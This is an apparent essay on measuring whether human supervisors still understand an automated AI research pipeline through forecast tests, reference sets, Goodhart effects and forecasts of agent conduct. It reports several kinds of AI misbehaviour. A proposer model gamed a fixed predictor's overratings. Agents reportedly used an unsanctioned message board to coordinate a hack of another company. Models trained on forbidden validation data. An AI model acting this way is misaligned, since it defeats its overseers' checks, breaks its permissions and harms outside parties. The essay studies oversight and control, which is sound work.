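The objections suggest a stronger test than a single accuracy score. It has four parts, and the tester reports a separate score for each.

The first part uses familiar cases, such as ordinary runs with small changes to their settings. A supervisor can do well on these cases by remembering past results, so a good score shows only that she has useful experience.

The second part uses new cases that nobody has deliberately broken, such as a larger model or a different kind of text. A supervisor who relies on the usual score will predict poorly if the new cases score well above or below it.

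In the third part, the tester intervenes by removing a component, replacing it or changing two things at once. Some interventions should have large effects and others almost none, so that a supervisor can't pass by always predicting damage or always predicting no change. The tester tells her everything relevant about the change and asks for probabilities, so that an unlucky random seed doesn't count too heavily against her.

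The fourth part scores her reasons, which she writes before the results arrive. Persuasive reasons can be wrong, so the tester should not ask a marker how convincing they are. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) offers a better method, designed for explanations written by AI models. People read an explanation and judge whether it implies an answer to a new question. If it does, the researchers check that answer against what the model does. Otherwise, they leave the question out.

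A tester can check a supervisor's reasons by asking a colleague who hasn't seen her forecasts to answer several follow-up questions from each reason. The colleague writes "doesn't follow" when the reason doesn't imply an answer. The tester then runs the follow-up experiments. The score should include both how many questions the colleague could answer and how many of those answers were right, because a vague reason might imply only one obvious, correct answer.

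A supervisor's reasons for a forecast need a separate score because a good forecast can't make up for a bad reason. A supervisor who gives the wrong reason for a correct forecast was probably lucky or used a regularity, while chance may have decided the result when the reason is right but the forecast is wrong. But a poor reason doesn't prove poor understanding. Hempel points out that a mechanic may be very good at diagnosing engine trouble without being able to state the general laws behind the diagnosis. The same may be true of a supervisor who predicts the results of interventions well but explains them badly.

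### Two supervisors and a missing component

Suppose Maya and Tom supervise the same pipeline. Each has forecast the validation scores of 30 ordinary runs, with an average error of 0.4 points. The tester can't tell them apart by their accuracy on these runs.

The tester now removes QK-Norm, the step that ended the loss spikes in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. He asks for predictions about the model with and without it, at the usual learning rate and at three times that rate, and runs each version five times with different seeds.

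| Version | Tom's forecast | Maya's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With QK-Norm, usual rate | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| With QK-Norm, triple rate | 61.6 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
| Without QK-Norm, usual rate | 61.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Without QK-Norm, triple rate | 61.1 | Diverges | Diverged in 4 of 5 runs |

Tom expected the higher learning rate to lower the result by 0.4 points and the missing component to lower it by 0.5, so he subtracted both from 62.0. This worked well enough until the two changes occurred together. Tom had given divergence a 5 per cent chance, and Maya 85 per cent. Over the five runs, her average Brier score is 0.16 and his is 0.72.

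Tom's reason was that removing a component usually worsens the result by about half a point. Maya wrote that QK-Norm limits the numbers the model uses to compare words, and that without it large updates would make those numbers grow until training broke down. A colleague can use Maya's reason, but not Tom's, to make further predictions: the numbers should start growing before the loss shoots up, limiting them in some other way should prevent the divergence, and shuffling the data differently should not prevent it.

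Suppose a third supervisor, Leo, had read that models without QK-Norm tend to diverge at high learning rates. He would have made the same forecast as Maya, so the intervention alone could not have distinguished them. But if he wrote only that this is known to happen, a reader could not use his reason to answer the follow-up questions either.

Maya may also have read her explanation somewhere, and may know nothing about the other components. The tester therefore needs to remove several.

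## Whether forecast scores can track understanding of an automated research pipeline

The test that Maya and Tom took shows how well they knew the pipeline that week, but pipelines change quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models now "lead" 26 per cent of its research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Lead" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic also warned that AI's growing role could make increasingly capable systems harder for people to understand or control, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

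A company that wants to know whether its supervisors are losing their understanding of its automated research pipeline could test them every month and plot the scores. Suppose Maya, a supervisor, gets 78 per cent of yes-or-no questions right in January and 60 per cent in June. Her understanding may have declined, or she may know as much as before.

### When the pipeline chooses the experiments

A team learns little from a result that everyone expects. If an experiment succeeds with probability *p*, its outcome provides −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information on average. That is 1 bit when *p* is 50 per cent and 0.47 bits when it is 90 per cent. As agents get better at choosing informative experiments, they skip more of the predictable ones, and the supervisor's accuracy falls.

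Suppose the agents propose 100 experiments a month. Sixty are routine, and Maya predicts 90 per cent of those correctly. The other 40 are unfamiliar, and she predicts 60 per cent of those correctly. In January the agents run everything, and she gets 54 + 24 = 78 right. In June they skip the routine experiments, and she gets 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent.

Agents that choose experiments they expect to work can raise a supervisor's accuracy. In Bansal and colleagues' test, Fable 5.1's intended improvements worked far more often than Kimi K3's. If a team switched from Kimi K3 to Fable 5.1, a supervisor who always predicted an improvement would score much higher without having learned anything.

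The agents' choices may change a lot within a few months. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the leading models' efficiency in using computing time against that of human experts. The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since then (plausible range 1.7 to 5.0). The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

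A result can also be hard to predict but not worth having. If a change has no effect, the random seeds determine whether the altered run beats its reference. The result then carries a full bit of information, but only about the seeds. A pipeline that picked the experiments with forecasts closest to 50 per cent would run many such experiments, and Maya's accuracy would fall towards 50 per cent whatever she knew.

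The tester can detect these effects with a fixed reference set, a large collection of finished experiments whose results Maya has never seen. Each month she forecasts a random 20 of them. She gets each question only once, because she might remember it, and the tester withholds the results until she has answered them all. A set of 240 experiments would last a year.

The tester also draws a random sample from all the experiments the agents propose, before the agents decide which to run. Someone then runs the sampled experiments, even those the agents reject. In the example, Maya would score about 78 per cent on such a sample in both January and June.

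Weighting the answers requires fewer experiments, but it works only if the agents leave some of their choices to chance. Suppose they run all 40 unfamiliar experiments and a random 10 of the 60 routine ones. Maya correctly predicts 9 of the routine results and 24 of the unfamiliar ones, so she scores 33 out of 50, or 66 per cent. Each routine experiment had a one-in-six chance of running, so the tester counts each routine answer six times, which gives (54 + 24)/100 = 78 per cent again. This doesn't work if the agents never run a certain kind of proposal, because there are no answers of that kind to weight.

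### When the proposals change

The agents' proposals also change over time. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured how much this can worsen forecasts. They trained a language model, the proposer, to suggest better ways of training other language models. They estimate that testing 25,600 suggestions, at 45 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) each, would take more than 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. So instead of testing every suggestion, they had a second language model, the predictor, estimate how much each one would lower the loss, and they rewarded the proposer according to those estimates.

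The predictor never changed, but it could read records of real experiments. In one version of the study, it had the same 100 records throughout. In the other, Lin and colleagues periodically ran 31 to 38 of the suggestions that the predictor rated highest and gave it the results. After three such updates, it had 200 records. They added a fourth update when they extended the training to study the predictor's reliability.

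The researchers tested the predictor on 60 research situations from tasks kept out of training, each with a history of earlier experiments. The proposer made four suggestions for each situation, and the researchers ran them all and counted how often the predictor had put two suggestions for the same situation in the right order, which would happen half the time by chance. With fixed records, it ordered 72 per cent of pairs correctly early in training (step 16) and 37 per cent at the end (step 128). With updated records, its accuracy stayed between 61 and 69 per cent.

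The proposers in the two versions had learned to make different suggestions, so Lin and colleagues also had the predictor rank the same set of suggestions twice, once with the initial records and once with the latest ones.

| Training step | Pairs in the right order, initial records | Pairs in the right order, latest records |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49% | 64% |
| 96 | 46% | 61% |
| 128 | 44% | 61% |

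The predictor did worse than chance because the proposer learned to suggest whatever the predictor overrated. One suggestion changed how much text a NanoChat model (one of a family of small language models) processes between adjustments. The initial records did not cover this change, and the predictor rated it between +0.7 and +1.25 on the reward scale, although its real value was about −1.46. When the records stayed fixed, the share of NanoChat suggestions that included the change rose from about 30 to 79 per cent. In the other version, the researchers ran seven suggestions that included it, and five made the model worse. The predictor then rated the change −1.66, and its share fell to 8 per cent.

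The same could happen to a supervisor if the agents learn from her approvals. The agents would propose more of the changes she likes, including those she likes for bad reasons. But the forecaster in this study was a language model, and a person might notice an unfamiliar kind of proposal and become more cautious.

The predictor with fixed records knew as much at step 128 as at step 16. Whether it understood as much depends on what it was supposed to understand. If Maya knows the January pipeline perfectly but hasn't kept up since, she still knows as much about machine learning, but she doesn't understand the June pipeline very well. A lower score on new proposals then reflects a real gap in her understanding, unlike the fall in her accuracy that occurred only because the agents skipped the routine experiments.

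Comparing three scores helps to separate the explanations.

| Fixed reference set | Random sample of proposals | Experiments the agents chose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Falls | The agents are choosing less predictable experiments |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | The proposals have moved beyond what she knows, or have become harder for anyone to predict |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | She has forgotten things or is making less effort |
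| Rises | Steady | Steady | She has seen some of the answers |

The tester can use Lin and colleagues' comparison to find out whether new proposals are harder for everyone to predict. An AI model forecasts the same new experiments twice, once with January's records and once with June's. If it does well only with June's records, the results are still predictable, and Maya could catch up by studying recent experiments. If it does badly both times, she may not be at fault.

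Lin and colleagues also found that the proposer's average improvement was larger when the records were updated with the highest-rated suggestions (17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of loss) than with randomly chosen ones (10.8). A supervisor who wants to catch up should therefore look first at the recent experiments she would have been most hopeful about. But the tester still needs a random sample to score her, because she is more likely to have overrated the proposals she likes best.

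### When supervisors copy an AI forecast

Suppose Maya, a supervisor, correctly predicts the results of 62 out of 100 experiments on her own, and an AI forecaster correctly predicts 80. When she sees its forecasts before giving her own, she also gets 80 right. If the company then installs a forecaster that gets 85 right, her score rises to 85, although she may only be copying its forecasts.

Every month, the tester should collect the supervisor's answers both before and after she sees the AI forecast. For a numerical forecast, the tester can express the supervisor's reliance on the AI as a percentage. If she first predicts a gain of 0.2 points, sees an AI forecast of 1.0 and changes her answer to 0.8, she has moved 0.6 of the 0.8 points between her first forecast and the AI's, or 75 per cent.

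For yes-or-no forecasts, the tester can look at the experiments where the supervisor overrules the AI. If she overrules it ten times and is right six times, she gains six correct answers and loses four, so she scores 82 instead of the AI's 80. If she is right only four times, she scores 78. A supervisor with an even chance of being right each time would still get six or more out of ten right 38 per cent of the time, so the tester needs to combine several months of these cases.

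The answer that matters depends on the decision. A team that wants to choose good experiments cares about the final answer, whoever supplied it, but a team that relies on Maya to notice when the AI forecaster goes wrong needs to know how often she correctly overrules it. Maya may also give careless first answers if she knows that only the final ones count, so both need to count. If her first answers improve because she has learned from the AI's forecasts, that improvement reflects a real gain in knowledge.

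### When the score becomes a target

A company might give supervisors a bonus for good forecasts, or let agents work with less oversight once their supervisors score above 75 per cent. Supervisors would then have reasons to raise their scores without learning anything. If a supervisor is right about 65 per cent of ordinary questions and replaces half of them with questions she has a 95 per cent chance of getting right, her expected accuracy rises to 80 per cent.

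A supervisor gets her best expected Brier score on a given question by stating her true belief, but she can also improve her score by choosing easier questions. If she is 95 per cent sure of an answer and her confidence is justified, her expected score is about 0.05 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a question on which she can only say 50 per cent.

Managers could have the same effect by changing the work, for example by having the agents run small variations of familiar experiments or by postponing a major change until after the test. The score would be accurate, but the company would have made the pipeline's work less interesting to get it.

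When training rewards an estimate, the estimate can end up higher than the real result. Lin and colleagues wanted their proposer to make suggestions that worked, but they trained it on predicted gains. With fixed records, predicted rewards exceeded real ones by about 2.0 at step 96, on a scale from −6 to 6. In the version with updated records, real experiments kept the gap below 1.

To make the score harder to manipulate, someone who doesn't report to the supervisors' manager should pick the questions by a fixed rule and keep them secret until test day. The tester should publish how well a simple baseline did on the same questions. If a supervisor's accuracy rises from 65 to 80 per cent while the baseline's rises from 55 to 70, the questions probably got easier. The company can use a poor score as a reason to investigate and attach no reward to a good one. Supervisors could still want to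 avoid an investigation, but they would have less to gain from manipulating the score.

### Forecasting what the agents will do

These scores all measure how well supervisors predict results. A supervisor could predict every result and still not know what the agents will do to get it, or what else they might do. Asking supervisors to forecast the agents' actions would test this knowledge.

The difference also matters for the models that a pipeline produces. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss of the company's models, which it has tracked for years, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. It has since fallen below 0.8, where strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity have appeared. Yet the post says it was "not at all clear a priori" that those abilities would appear at those values. Someone could have forecast the loss perfectly and still been surprised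 by what the model could do.

Agents can behave in surprising ways that correct forecasts of their test scores would not reveal. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of another company.

A tester can ask about three kinds of conduct:

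- What will the agents try next? For example, "What share of the next 100 proposals will change the optimiser?"
- When will they stop? For example, "If run 7's loss has not improved by step 6,000, how likely are the agents to stop it before step 7,000?"
- Will they stay within their permissions? For example, "How likely is it that an agent will train on the validation examples this week?"

Last month's figure is a natural baseline for forecasting what the agents will try next, but it can be far off. In Lin and colleagues' study, the share of suggestions that included a certain optimiser rose from 7 to 78 per cent for one family of models and fell to zero for another. The predictor had rated this optimiser highly for the first family and poorly for the second. A supervisor who knew those ratings and knew that the proposer was learning from them could have foreseen both changes.

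Questions about permissions need an answer key that doesn't rely on the agents' own reports. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor read the transcripts and logs of every run and flag submissions that had broken the rules, then checked each flagged submission by hand. In a third of the confirmed cases, the model being tested had trained on the validation set, which every task forbade. Checking flagged submissions removes false alarms but doesn't reveal violations the auditor missed, so people should also read a random sample of unflagged runs.

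Reading all of a pipeline's records may be impossible. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes investigators who used an AI model to search an incident's records because a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one. If an AI auditor shares a blind spot with the agents it checks, it may miss a violation and mark a supervisor's correct prediction wrong.

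### Choosing questions when thousands of agents are running

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study took nine minutes per question. At that pace, a supervisor would need 4,500 hours to answer one question about each agent, so she can only answer questions about a sample.

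The precision of a random sample depends mostly on its own size. With 200 independent questions, a supervisor's measured accuracy will usually be within 7 percentage points of what she would score on all possible questions, whether there are 3,000 agents or 30,000.

The cases that already reach people are a poor substitute for a representative sample. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most serious to a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two in every 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A supervisor who saw only those 50 would learn a lot about the agents' worst behaviour but very little about how they ordinarily work.

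A simple random sample would contain almost no serious cases. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would have a 2 per cent chance of including any blocked ones.

The tester can sample blocked and allowed actions separately. For instance, a supervisor could read what led up to ten actions that the monitor blocked and ten similar ones that it allowed, then estimate the probability of a block in each case. The tester can also ask her how many actions the monitor will block next week and what the most common reason will be. Good answers would show that she understands what the agents attempt and how the monitor responds, but the tester would learn nothing from them about violations that the monitor misses.

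### Four indicators

Four scores would cover most of this, each measured as a skill score against a baseline, except the one for overruling the AI.

| Indicator | Decision it could support | Decision it should not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Skill on the fixed reference set, without AI help | Whether a supervisor needs more training or practice | Whether she can supervise a pipeline that has changed |
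| Skill on a random sample of current proposals, without AI help | Whether she may reject experiments without running them | Whether she knows why experiments succeed or fail |
| Correct answers gained or lost by overruling the AI forecast | Whether to let AI forecasts choose routine experiments | Whether the AI will stay accurate on new kinds of proposal |
| Skill at forecasting conduct | Whether to postpone giving the agents more permissions | Whether it is safe to give them more |

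To find out whether a supervisor knows why experiments succeed or fail, a team would still need interventions and follow-up questions, as in the test of Maya and Tom.

When supervisors forecast the agents' conduct, a low score should count for more than a high one. If supervisors can't predict what the agents will do with their present permissions, the company has a good reason not to add more. A high score doesn't establish that adding more is safe, because the sample may have contained no serious violations and agents may behave differently with new permissions.

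Monthly scores are too noisy to support any of these decisions. If Maya's true accuracy stays at 70 per cent, her score on 20 questions can easily be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. A tester needs about 350 independent questions in each of two periods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent between them.

Four supervisors who each answer 20 questions a month give 240 answers a quarter. If they all forecast different experiments, the tester could reliably detect a fall of about 12 points in their average accuracy. If they forecast the same 60 experiments and tend to make the same mistakes, the fall might have to be as large as 24 points to be detected reliably. It is therefore better to give them mostly different experiments, with a few shared ones for comparing the supervisors.

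The company should decide beforehand what it will do about a low score. For example, it could review the missed forecasts after one low quarter and stop extending the agents' permissions after two in a row. If chance alone produces a low quarter one time in ten and the quarters are independent, it produces two in a row only one time in a hundred.

### The case for using them anyway

A company without forecast scores still has to decide how closely to supervise its agents. It could ask supervisors whether they still understand the pipeline, but they can be overconfident, as the fighter pilots were. Staff surveys have a similar weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, refers to earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's measure of how much work Claude leads has a different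 problem. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

A forecast of a result can be checked against the result itself, which neither the supervisor's confidence nor an AI model's opinion can change. This comparison also makes mistakes visible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi discusses a METR investigation which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3). He writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but because Greenblatt had given a number, others could compare it with the estimate and ask what he had missed.

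Twenty forecasts a month take each supervisor only about three hours. If the pipeline runs 1,000 experiments a month, running 20 randomly chosen proposals adds at most 2 per cent to the computing time, assuming they are of ordinary size.

Even an ambiguous score can help a team decide what to do next. Suppose that over two quarters, four supervisors have all become less accurate at predicting the results of experiments that the agents choose to run. If their scores on the reference set and on random proposals have stayed steady, the agents have probably just become better at avoiding predictable experiments, and the team can leave the supervisors' training unchanged. If the scores on random proposals have fallen too, the supervisors can start by reviewing their least accurate forecasts to find out what has changed.
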